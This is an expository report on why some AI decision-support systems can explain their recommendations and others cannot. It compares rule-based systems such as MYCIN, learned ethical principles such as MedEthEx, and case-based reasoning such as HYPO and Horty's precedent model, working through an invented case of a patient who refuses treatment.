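# Why some AI decision-support systems can explain their recommendations and others cannot: case-based reasoning and neural classifiers compared

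## What it means for a system to explain a recommendation

A decision-support system is a computer program that takes in facts about a situation and recommends a course of action to a person, who remains free to do something else. Banks use such programs to score loan applicants, courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and medical staff use them for a growing number of tasks. Some programs apply rules that a person can read, some search past cases for one like the current case, and others put the facts through a long calculation whose numbers were set by training on many examples.

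People who receive a recommendation often want to know the reason for it, and the program's design limits what anyone can tell them. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence study how to provide such reasons, but they have never agreed on what "interpretability" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. It is safer to define a few narrower terms and try them on a simple example.

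### An invented case

This report uses one invented case throughout. A patient refuses a treatment, and a system must rank two options, "try again to persuade" and "accept the refusal". The option it ranks first is its recommendation, or preference. Three yes/no features describe the patient: h (serious harm is likely without treatment), d (there is doubt that the refusal is informed) and b (the treatment is burdensome). Each feature is 1 for yes or 0 for no, so eight different patients are possible. The patient in this case has h=1, d=1 and b=0.

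When Meier, Hein and colleagues published *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* in 2022, they knew of only one earlier attempt at an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics. It was a prototype that Anderson, Anderson and Armen described in 2006, and it dealt only with competent patients who refuse a beneficial treatment.

A rule-based system, such as the 1970s diagnosis program MYCIN, uses if-then rules. Suppose such a system has only one rule for refusals: if serious harm is likely and there is doubt that the refusal is informed, try again; otherwise, accept the refusal. Both conditions hold for this patient, so the system outputs "try again".

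A case-based system works from a case base, a store of past cases with their outcomes. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that the case base contains two patients. The first had h=1, d=1 and b=1, and the doctors tried again. The second had h=0, d=0 and b=1, and the doctors accepted the refusal. The new patient differs from the first in one feature and from the second in all three. The system follows the closer case, so its output is also "try again".

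A neural classifier is a network of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights in those sums. The classifier takes the three features and computes a score for each option, and "try again" scores higher. So all three systems give the doctor the same two words.

### Trace, explanation, justification

Any of the three systems can supply a trace, a record of the steps by which it reached its output. The rule-based system's trace is one line: h=1, d=1, rule applies. The case-based system can list the stored cases and count how many ways each differs from the new one. The classifier's trace is a complete list of multiplications and additions, which is no use to a doctor at the bedside. Having a trace is therefore little evidence that a system can explain its recommendations.

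An explanation is an account of why the system produced an output, while a justification is an account of why that output is the right one to act on. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, a survey of case-based reasoning (CBR) systems, Gates and Leake treat these as separate goals. Ordinary conversation tends not to separate them, because a sensible colleague who tells you how she reached a view usually gives you grounds for it as well.

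A bad rule can explain a recommendation without justifying it. Suppose the rule above were replaced with "if the treatment is not burdensome, try again; otherwise accept". The output for this patient would still be "try again", and the trace (b=0, rule applies) would show exactly how the system reached it. But the trace would be a poor justification, since the mildness of a treatment is no reason to press it on a patient who understood the risks and declined. The two rules agree on only four of the eight possible patients, including this one, so the fault would show up in other cases, such as a well-informed patient in no danger whom the doctors keep pestering about a mild treatment.

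Lipton recounts a real case of the same kind. Caruana and colleagues described a model in 2015 that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was in the data because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to triage patients, those with asthma would have received less aggressive treatment. An accurate explanation would have listed asthma as a reason for the low score, but using that score to guide treatment would still have been dangerous.

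### Faithful and merely convincing

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct.

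Suppose the hospital attaches a second program to the neural classifier. This program has learned from doctors' notes what reasons usually look like, and for the patient at hand it prints "the patient may not have understood the risks". A doctor would find that reasonable. But if the classifier's score is the same whatever the value of d, doubt about the patient's understanding played no part in the output. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of arrangement, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. People can also give plausible reasons that did not drive their decisions. Lipton cites reports that colleges credited "leadership" or "originality" for admissions decisions that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

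If the patient's family brings evidence that the patient understood everything, the recommendation will not change, because it never depended on the stated reason. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

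Asking doctors whether the explanation sounds right will not expose the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model would not need the explanation, so the doctors' judgments measure only its plausibility. Finding that users decide better with explanations than without them is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users favor the better-looking highlights, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers. A proper check must be able to refute the explanation, a requirement that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls independence. In the invented case, that means changing d and checking what happens to the score.

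With only eight possible patients, we can check them all. Real systems have too many possible inputs for that, and an explanation simpler than the model will leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, perhaps high for one task or group of similar inputs and low for another, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adopts their view. This seems right, though the doctor still needs to know whether her patient is one of the cases where the explanation holds.

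A system may also be correct, on the facts in its record, and give no reason. Lipton compares this with a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper and hears only the name of a conference. The advice may be sound, but she cannot combine it with what she knows. The same is true of the doctor who reads only "try again". She may have spoken with the patient an hour ago and no longer doubt that the refusal is informed, while the record still has d=1. Correcting that value would reverse the recommendation under the sensible rule, but she cannot learn this from the output alone. A colleague might use the facts in the record to write her a good justification for trying again, without knowing how the program reached its recommendation.

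### What makes a model transparent

Lipton divided the question of whether people can understand a model into several smaller ones. One is whether the model is simulatable, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. There is no standard test for this. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey of multiple-choice questions about what a given formula would output and counted the correct answers.

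A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree (a branching series of questions) that represents all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. He also describes algorithmic transparency, a property of the training procedure that matters more to engineers than to the doctor. One can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee this for modern deep networks.

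Lipton classes everything else as post-hoc. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method after the model has given its output, and it may be a sentence, a picture or a list of similar examples. It doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce predictive performance, but it may not show how the model works. Lipton says that humans are interpretable only in this sense, because the process by which we decide may differ from the process by which we explain.

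A model can be simulatable or decomposable without being both. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats every simulatable model as decomposable too, but a very small neural classifier looks like a counterexample. If it had three inputs and a dozen weights, a person with a calculator could reproduce its output, yet the intermediate sums might not correspond to anything a doctor could name. METHAD, the ethics adviser that Meier and colleagues built, is decomposable but hard to simulate. It is a network of 21 nodes and 54 connections, and its designers gave every node a meaning, such as patient autonomy. Ethicists can inspect the learned weights and judge whether they agree with the strength and direction of each. But the program passes values along the connections repeatedly until they settle, which would be tedious to do by hand.

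In this report, a transparent model is one whose steps a person can follow from input to output in terms they understand. A black box is a model whose steps a person cannot follow in this way, because the model is secret or too complex.

Secrecy and complexity call for different remedies. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity in programs such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. If a vendor refuses to show the hospital its rules, even a rule with two conditions is a black box to staff at the bedside, and publishing the rules solves the problem. If the rules are written in code, someone who reads code can translate them. If the program is a network with millions of weights, the hospital may have every weight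 and employ good engineers and still be unable to follow a single recommendation. The definition of a black box leaves out technical illiteracy because it is a fact about the reader.

### Ten thousand rules, a million cases

The readable systems so far have been tiny. Suppose the hospital's list grows to 10,000 rules, each a plain English sentence. At ten seconds a rule, reading the list once would take nearly 28 hours. Rules also interact. 10,000 rules form almost 50 million pairs, and checking every pair for conflicts at ten seconds each would take nearly sixteen years without a break. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) acknowledges that a person cannot simulate a model with a very large number of rules, even if each rule is simple. Lipton goes further and argues that rule-based systems, decision trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable,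 because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Meier and colleagues decided against rules for METHAD partly because the factors in clinical ethics interact in complex ways, and a list of rules covering them all would be very long and convoluted.

The doctor may need only the part of the list that decided about her patient. Lipton allows for this when he separates the size of a model from the amount of computation behind one output. A balanced tree of yes/no questions with 10,000 end points needs at most 14 questions to reach any of them, few enough for a doctor to follow. A list in which the first matching rule decides is harder to follow, because rule 7,212 applies only if none of the 7,211 rules above it match. In either design, a single path doesn't show her what the system would recommend for her next patient, or whether it contains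 another rule as bad as the one about mild treatments.

The procedure is easy to state: find the most similar stored case and copy its outcome. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* therefore counts such methods as algorithmically transparent, a looser use of the term than Lipton's. The doctor can read the retrieved case and judge whether it resembles her patient's. But reading a million stored cases at a minute each would take about eight years of full-time work, so she must trust that no other case is closer or have another program check.

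A short explanation is not much help either if its terms are unclear. Anyone can apply the rule "if component 3 exceeds 0.42, try again", but a doctor cannot understand it without knowing what component 3 is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* makes readily interpretable inputs a condition of decomposability, which rules out anonymous or heavily engineered features. Familiar terms can also mislead. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a linear model may suggest that vaccination raises or lowers the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

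Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it, and this applies to rules and cases too. A system's transparency depends on its size and vocabulary as well as its type. Type matters because rules and stored cases can be written in words doctors already use, so a hospital that prunes or indexes a long list of them may end up with something its staff can read. Shrinking a neural classifier leaves fewer numbers to interpret, but the hospital still has to find out what they mean.

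## Rule-based systems: a readable trace and what it leaves out

In the invented case, someone had to decide that d=1, meaning there was doubt about whether the refusal was informed. A rule-based system can infer this from a more basic fact. Suppose the hospital keeps its earlier persuasion rule, under which serious harm plus doubt means trying again. It also adds an invented belief rule: if the refusal rests on a false belief, there is doubt that it is informed.

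The system can use these rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the question to settle and looking for rules that could settle it. Here the question is which option to recommend. The persuasion rule bears on it and has two conditions, one about serious harm and one about doubt. No rule concludes anything about serious harm, so the program prompts the doctor, who answers yes. The belief rule concludes something about doubt, so the program checks that rule's one condition, which is about false beliefs. No rule covers those either, so the program prompts the doctor again, and she says that the patient wrongly thinks the drug causes blindness. Now the belief rule applies, then the persuasion rule, and the output is "try again".

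The doctor can question the program with two commands, WHY and HOW. If she types WHY when the program asks about false beliefs, it displays the belief rule, because that rule needs the fact. If she types WHY again, it displays the persuasion rule, one level up. After the program gives its recommendation, she can type HOW to see that the persuasion rule produced it. HOW applied to the doubt displays the belief rule, and HOW applied to the false belief displays only her own answer.

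### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN was a rule-based system that a Stanford group built to advise doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its WHY command began as a debugging aid that Edward Shortliffe added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realized that an English version would give physicians some idea of why MYCIN was asking a question. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added a HOW command.

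In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN explained its reasoning. The team wrote every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with a template for an English phrase, so the program could translate a new rule into English without anyone writing a description of it. During a consultation, MYCIN also built a "history tree". Each node held a goal, the question or rules the program had tried for it, and a note of which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed. The WHY command moved up this tree towards the main goal, and the HOW command moved down its branches.

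In one published exchange, MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help determine the category of the organism. It listed three established facts: the organism was gram-negative (a laboratory stain result), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then cited rule 37, which said that if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for one family of bacteria. The .8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from -1 (known to be false) to +1 (known to be true). When the user asked HOW the program had established the point about oxygen, it cited rule 27. When the user asked HOW it had established the stain result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

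These answers are largely faithful, because the program took them from the rules it had applied and its record of applying them. The explanations were less reliable about the rule interpreter, the part of MYCIN that selected and ran the rules. Programmers had written their own understanding of the interpreter into each explanation routine, and the routines did not read its code. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN could have kept describing how the old version worked.

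### The rule about tetracycline

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he recalls being surprised by how little the explanations could help a student. A student who asked WHY could learn only which rule needed a fact and what that rule concluded, not why the rule was correct.

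His example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled puzzling over this rule soon after he joined the project. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was right. The drug settles in a child's growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth, which people consider undesirable. MYCIN's rule left out these steps and linked the child's age directly to the advice against the drug. MYCIN could therefore explain its output by citing the rule, but it couldn't justify the rule itself.

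A doctor who knows the causal chain behind a rule also knows when to break it. If a child has an infection that may be fatal and tetracycline would treat it, stained teeth matter much less than the child's life. Clancey also describes an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who hadn't visited the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally came into contact with the organism. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried it to the Bay Area. MYCIN could not have diagnosed these patients from its rules, but a doctor who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of such cases.

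When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave tentative reasons after a long pause. An experienced doctor doesn't need to go through the intermediate steps, because they are the same from one patient to the next. It would therefore be unfair to blame the rule writers for forgetting to write the reasons down.

An explanation also has no natural stopping point. Asking how the drug binds to bone soon leads to chemical bonding theory. Clancey thought that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as damage to the teeth. The stopping point then depends on the listener, and a familiar explanation can be wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited this account. It still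 helps students remember the rule, but a doctor who relied on it to decide when to make an exception could go wrong.

### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey sorted the knowledge missing from MYCIN's rules into three kinds. Support is the justification for a rule, such as the causal chain by which tetracycline discolors teeth. Structure is how the subject's concepts are related, for example which diseases are kinds of infection and which causes are common. Strategy is the plan for what to consider first.

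MYCIN's rule about alcoholism shows how a list of conditions can hide a rule's structure and strategy. Under this rule, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria if five conditions hold: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the alcoholism is evidence for those bacteria. The conditions about meningitis make the program settle the general diagnosis before the specific one, and the age condition keeps it from asking doctors whether a child is an alcoholic. But the trace prints all five in the same format, so a student could easily conclude that being over 17 is a risk factor.

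Some of what the trace shows had no medical reason behind it. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. Its knowledge base also left some facts unstated, such as that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The two invented rules have the same gaps. Pressure from relatives, like a false belief, can make a refusal doubtful (structure). The program asks about serious harm first because, if there is none, it doesn't need to ask about the patient's beliefs (strategy). A patient who refuses because she fears blindness may want the treatment once she learns it carries no such risk (support). The doctor probably knows all this, but HOW would print none of it, so a new colleague would have to ask her.

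### Attempts to supply the missing knowledge

Clancey's remedy for the missing strategy was NEOMYCIN, which he and his colleagues made by reorganizing MYCIN's rules. MYCIN could already use rules about rules. For a patient with a pelvic abscess, one of these put rules mentioning one family of bacteria ahead of rules mentioning another. It left out the reason, which was that doctors should consider common causes first. NEOMYCIN represents such a plan as a general rule and separately stores which causes of each disease are common or unusual. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, a general rule to pursue unusual causes leads NEOMYCIN to consider listeria and two other groups of bacteria.

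Clancey's group needed many hours with the people who had written the original rules to work out what each condition was for. The new design also made explanation harder in one respect. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* points out that translating NEOMYCIN's general rules into English does not give a useful explanation. Presumably a doctor wants to hear about listeria in this patient rather than unusual causes in general. The new design also did not supply support, the knowledge that justifies the rules. Clancey compared several expert systems and found that none of them represented this knowledge.

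William Swartout tried to keep the justification from the start. His system, XPLAIN, generated a program to advise on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. According to Wallis and Shortliffe's *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (1981), an expert gave medical knowledge to a "Writer", which built the advising program and recorded its decisions. XPLAIN drew its explanations from that record, a set of medical principles and a model of the subject. It could therefore trace a piece of the finished program back to the knowledge behind it, which MYCIN could not do for the tetracycline rule. The principles themselves still needed a justification from somewhere else.

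Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that stored chains of causes and a complexity score for each concept. They asked it how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. For a user with little expertise, its explanation was that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. On request, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. Users could therefore choose where the explanation stopped, within the level of detail the builders had provided. Where the builders chose not to break a step down further, they could attach a short written justification, but the program could not reason about that text.

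In 1993 Clancey wrote that his division into strategy, structure and support "holds up", but he had changed his mind about support. He had originally thought of it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a design rationale, which should record what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. For the hospital, a note might read, "We dropped the rule about mild treatments because it led doctors to pester well-informed patients." Such a note would be very useful to whoever edits the rules next, but it would show only that the new rule is better than the old one, not that the new rule is good.

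Clancey also came to think that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how it relates to the practices of the people who use it. For example, pediatricians who have seen stained teeth can supply the reason for the tetracycline rule themselves, but the young Clancey, a computer scientist with the same printout, could not. The printout was still useful, because he could read the rule and find the gap in it. He says people could examine and improve MYCIN's rules because they were explicit.

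### Learning the rule from experts' verdicts

People wrote all of these rules by hand. Experts often find it easier to judge a case than to state a principle, so a program might instead derive the principle from their judgments. MedEthEx, the early program Meier and colleagues knew of for advising on refusals of treatment, does this. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes its training.

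The program scores each option from -2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Trying again always scores -1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. Three levels of possible harm, three of possible benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, called this a "very confined ethical universe", though he liked the program's logic.

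The researchers trained it on four cases. They took the verdicts from the work of bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their team. Each number in this table is the correct option's score minus the other option's score.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Verdict | Harm prevented | Good done | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | -4 | -4 | +3 |
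| A drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of untrue rumors | Accept | 0 | -2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he is convinced that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | -2 |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | +4 | -2 |

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The four rows are the positive examples. Swapping the two options in each row reverses the signs and gives four negative examples. The learned principle is a set of clauses, each setting minimum values for the three differences. One option is preferable to another if at least one clause holds.

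The rumor case and the surgery case show how the program finds a minimum. Trying again was wrong for the patient who believed the rumors, where the differences in favor of trying again are 0 on harm, +2 on good and -2 on autonomy. It was right for the patient with the growth, where they are 0, +4 and -2. The cases differ only in the good done, so a clause that covers the surgery case must require more than 2 on that duty, and the program set the minimum at 3. In the religious refusal case, trying again was wrong despite scoring +4 on both harm and good, because the difference on autonomy was -3. The clauses that favor trying again therefore also require at least -2 on autonomy.

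After leaving out minimums that every case meets, one option is preferable to the other if at least one of these holds:

- autonomy ≥ 3
- harm prevented ≥ -1, good done ≥ -3 and autonomy ≥ -1
- harm prevented ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ -2
- good done ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ -2

Under these clauses, a doctor should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or lose a great deal of good. Of the 18 cases, the nine fully autonomous refusals all get "accept". Of the other nine, seven get "try again", and two get "accept" because there is no harm to prevent and at most a modest good to gain.

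### Citing the cases behind a principle

The invented patient fits this scheme if we assume that the treatment would prevent serious harm and do no further good. The differences in favor of trying again are then +4 for harm, 0 for good and -2 for autonomy, which satisfies the clause "harm prevented ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ -2". The program formed that clause to cover the man who was convinced he had no cancer, so a system could justify "try again" by citing both the principle and his case. If the family showed that the patient understood everything, the difference on autonomy would fall to -3, the recommendation would change to "accept", and the system would cite the religious refusal instead.

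Anderson and Anderson (2014) proposed this kind of defense for a more general system, GenEth. It keeps each clause linked to the cases that gave rise to it, so a user can look up those cases and where they came from. GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it treats all actions as equally preferable, then raises the principle's minimums until no negative example satisfies them. If this also excludes a positive example, it adds another clause.

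In GenEth, an ethicist supplies the relevant features with each case, rather than starting from a fixed list of duties, and the program checks for contradictions. Suppose that an automated car should take over from a driver who is speeding for no reason, but should leave the controls to one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. If the only features recorded are speeding and the driver's autonomy, and each has the same degree in both cases, then the cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts. The program detects this contradiction, which might go unnoticed for years in a hand-written list of rules, and the ethicist must then add a feature, such as preventing harm to people, or use a finer scale.

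All of this depends on agreement among experts, who supply the verdicts, choose the features and decide what counts as a +1 or a +2. Burden, the third feature of the invented case, has no duty of its own in MedEthEx, so someone would have to count it as a harm or a loss of benefit before the program could use it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the system can learn a principle only as far as ethicists agree about particular cases.

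In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson consider what happens if ethicists do not agree. They argue that most ethicists reject relativism and that consensus has grown on many questions, including slavery. They add that describing a dilemma precisely may settle a dispute, or at least show what it is about. They also say that machines probably should not act where ethicists disagree. This restriction is sensible, but it does not show that ethicists are right when they agree. The "Ethical Turing Test" that Anderson and Anderson used to check GenEth's principles has the same limit, because it compares the system's judgments with those of ethicists.

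Clancey's question about tetracycline applies here too. MedEthEx's principle gives more weight to preventing harm than to doing good, and Anderson and colleagues note that the philosopher W. D. Ross held the same view. They also explain that the doctor should try again with the cancer patient because the patient will die sooner and might later regret losing the extra months. Those reasons appear in the article but not in the program, which has only the values +2, +2 and -2. A system that reasons directly from stored cases could keep more of the patient's story, but a doctor who disputes the experts' verdict would still need to know why they reached it.

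## Case-based systems: reasons drawn from past decisions

A case-based system proposes what people did in a similar earlier case, so it needs no general rule. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, compare this to a doctor whose new patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier, and who uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment as a guide. They add that the reminder must come from important symptoms "and not the patient's hair-color, say". Someone has to build that distinction into a program.

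### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps. In the invented case, the program first retrieves the stored patient whose features (h=1, d=1, b=1) are closest to the new patient's (h=1, d=1, b=0). It then reuses what the doctors did for the stored patient, changing it where the circumstances differ. For example, if the earlier team tried again through an interpreter and the new patient speaks the doctors' language, the program can leave out the interpreter. In the third step, revision, someone tests the proposal and repairs it if it fails. Finally, the program retains the new case and its outcome for use with later patients.

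Revision is harder in ethics than in diagnosis. Aamodt and Plaza list three ways to test a solution: try it in the real world, try it in a model, or have a teacher evaluate it. A wrong diagnosis often comes to light because the patient fails to recover. No later event similarly shows that doctors should have accepted a patient's refusal of treatment, and a model can only predict events. A system that advises on ethics therefore depends almost entirely on the teacher's evaluation.

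The invented cases also contain very little information. Each is a short list of values with a verdict attached, whereas Aamodt and Plaza expect a typical case to be much richer. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored each patient's observed features together with the causal explanation of the diagnosis. Such a case can include some of what Clancey called support, the knowledge he could not find behind MYCIN's rule about tetracycline.

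### How weights settle a moral question

To find the closest case, a program needs a measure of similarity. A common one gives each feature a weight and compares two cases like this:

similarity = total weight of the features on which the cases agree ÷ total weight of all features

The two stored patients from the start of the report illustrate the effect of the weights. The first, P1, had all three features, and the doctors tried again. The second, P0, had only b, and the doctors accepted the refusal. The current patient matches P1 on h and d and doesn't match P0 on any feature, so P1 is closer whatever the weights are.

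A different patient faces serious harm, fully understands this and refuses a mild treatment (h=1, d=0, b=0). She agrees with P1 only on h and with P0 only on d. If the hospital gives h a weight of 3, d a weight of 2 and b a weight of 1, her similarity to P1 is 3/6 and to P0 is 2/6, so the system recommends trying again. If the hospital swaps the weights of h and d, it recommends accepting her refusal. Whether to keep pressing a patient who understands the danger is an old dispute between preventing harm and respecting autonomy, and the system's answer depends on which of these two weights is larger. MedEthEx, the program that learned a principle from four verdicts, would recommend accepting her refusal.

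The trace would give the two similarities, 0.50 and 0.33, and the doctor could check the arithmetic, but she would have to look up the weights to discover that somebody had ranked danger above understanding. Similarly, Aamodt and Plaza argue that systems that compare features without an explicit store of general knowledge may still contain a lot of that knowledge, hidden in the way they match cases.

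Some case-based systems explicitly represent the general knowledge they use to match cases. PROTOS, built by Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter, kept its cases in a network of related concepts. When a user entered an unfamiliar feature, the program prompted the user to explain how it related to that network. Systems of this type can explain why two cases match and how strong the match is. However, someone has to supply extensive general knowledge, which reasoning from cases seemed to make unnecessary.

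### Citing, distinguishing and countering

Lawyers have long argued from past cases rather than averaging them. Kevin Ashley's HYPO, a system for trade secret law, came out of Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts. It used precedents to build arguments for both parties to a dispute, without aiming at a single answer.

HYPO reasoned from factors, which are features fixed in advance as favoring one side. A standard example is *Mason*, in which a restaurant owner claimed that the Jack Daniel distillery had used his secret cocktail recipe. One factor favored the distillery, because anyone could work out the recipe by studying the drink. Another favored Mason, because the distillery knew the recipe was confidential. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) encodes an older case, *Yokana*, the same way, as three factors and a loss for the plaintiff.

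An argument in this style has three turns:

- The distillery's side cites *Yokana*. That plaintiff lost, and there too a competitor could have worked out the secret from the product.
- Mason's side distinguishes *Yokana* by pointing to a difference that matters, which is that the plaintiff there had told outsiders the secret. It then counters with *American Precision*, a case the plaintiff won although competitors could have worked out the secret. That case also shares a further factor with Mason's, because the defendant knew the information was confidential.
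- The distillery's side distinguishes *American Precision* in turn. There an employee had taken materials from the plaintiff to the new employer, and nobody did that to Mason.

Each turn names particular cases and differences, so the other side always has something specific to dispute. The same moves work on the invented patients. Suppose a patient in serious danger refuses a burdensome treatment, and there is no doubt about her understanding. The side that favors trying again cites P1, who was also in danger and faced a burdensome treatment. The other side replies that P1's refusal was doubtful and this one isn't, and cites P0, who understood everything and whose doctors accepted the refusal. The first side answers that P0 was in no danger. The doctor now knows exactly what the two sides disagree about, but the exchange doesn't determine which side wins.

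Vincent Aleven's CATO taught this kind of argument to law students. It added a hierarchy that linked factors to broader issues, so the program could generate arguments about whether a difference between cases mattered. If the hospital's records were more detailed, they might show that an earlier patient refused because of a false belief, while the new one refuses under pressure from her relatives. One side could use this difference to distinguish the earlier case. The other could downplay it, since a false belief and family pressure both cast doubt on whether a refusal is the patient's own. The first side could then emphasize the difference again, because correcting a false belief takes a conversation with the patient, while relieving the pressure means dealing with her family. Both replies rely on links that a person drew when building the hierarchy.

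### When a precedent forces an outcome

Sometimes one side has no grounds for distinguishing a new case from a precedent. John Horty's result model describes this situation precisely, using *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a conclusion that held in one case must hold in another where the grounds for it are at least as strong. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains the idea roughly as follows: a new case should have the same outcome as a precedent if it has at least the factors that supported that outcome and no additional factors against it.

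*When Precedents Clash* (2024) writes this as two conditions on sets. In the invented case, h and d favor "try again" and b favors "accept". Let T(x) be the factors in case x that favor trying again, and A(x) those that favor accepting. A precedent P in which the doctors tried again forces the same outcome for a new case N if

T(P) ⊆ T(N) and A(N) ⊆ A(P)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". For a precedent in which the doctors accepted, T and A change places.

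P1 has T = {h, d} and A = {b}. The current patient has T = {h, d} and A empty, so both conditions hold and P1 forces "try again". In P1, the doctors tried again with a patient who faced the same danger and whose refusal was just as doubtful, even though the treatment was burdensome. That burden is absent now, so the grounds for trying again are at least as strong, and no one has to decide how much burden a given danger would justify.

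Suppose the next patient is in no serious danger, but her refusal is doubtful and her treatment burdensome, {d, b}. P1 forces nothing here, because h is missing. P0 forces nothing either, because there was no doubt in P0's case. The doctors are free to decide, and they accept the refusal. Their decision becomes a new precedent, P2. It covers everything that P0 covered, so P0 can drop out. The two remaining precedents sort the eight possible patients like this:

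| Factors present | What the precedents force | Why |
|---|---|---|
| h, d, b | Try again | Same as P1 |
| h, d | Try again | P1 without the burden |
| d, b | Accept | Same as P2 |
| b | Accept | P2 without the doubt |
| h, b | Nothing | P1 had doubt; P2 had no serious danger |
| h | Nothing | P1 had doubt; P2 had burden |
| d | Nothing | P1 had serious danger; P2 had burden |
| none | Nothing | P1 had danger and doubt; P2 had burden |

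The last row describes the well-informed patient in no danger whom the doctors, following the bad rule, pressed about a mild treatment. Neither precedent forbids that. A similarity measure would have decided her case and the other three open ones, because there is always a nearest neighbor. The result model leaves all four open, which avoids implying that the precedents settle them but gives the doctors no recommendation.

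As the number of factors grows, the share of possible cases that a precedent leaves undecided grows quickly. Suppose there are twenty factors, ten for each side, and a precedent has three for each side. The precedent settles a new case only if that case has the same three factors for the winning side and lacks the seven opposing factors that the precedent lacked. The other ten factors can take any value. That makes 1,024 combinations out of 1,048,576, so one precedent settles about a thousandth of the possible cases. A hospital would see the same few combinations again and again, but it would still need many precedents or another method for the rest.

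Precedents can also contradict each other. If a night team accepted the refusal of a patient with h and d only, its decision would violate the constraint from P1. For the next patient with h and d, one precedent would then force "try again" and the other would force "accept". Horty calls such a case base inconsistent. HYPO gives all precedents equal standing, which suits a program that generates arguments for both sides but does not help choose between these two. *When Precedents Clash* adds courts and the order of events to the model. A hospital could likewise let a later ruling by its ethics committee replace a decision made on the ward at night.

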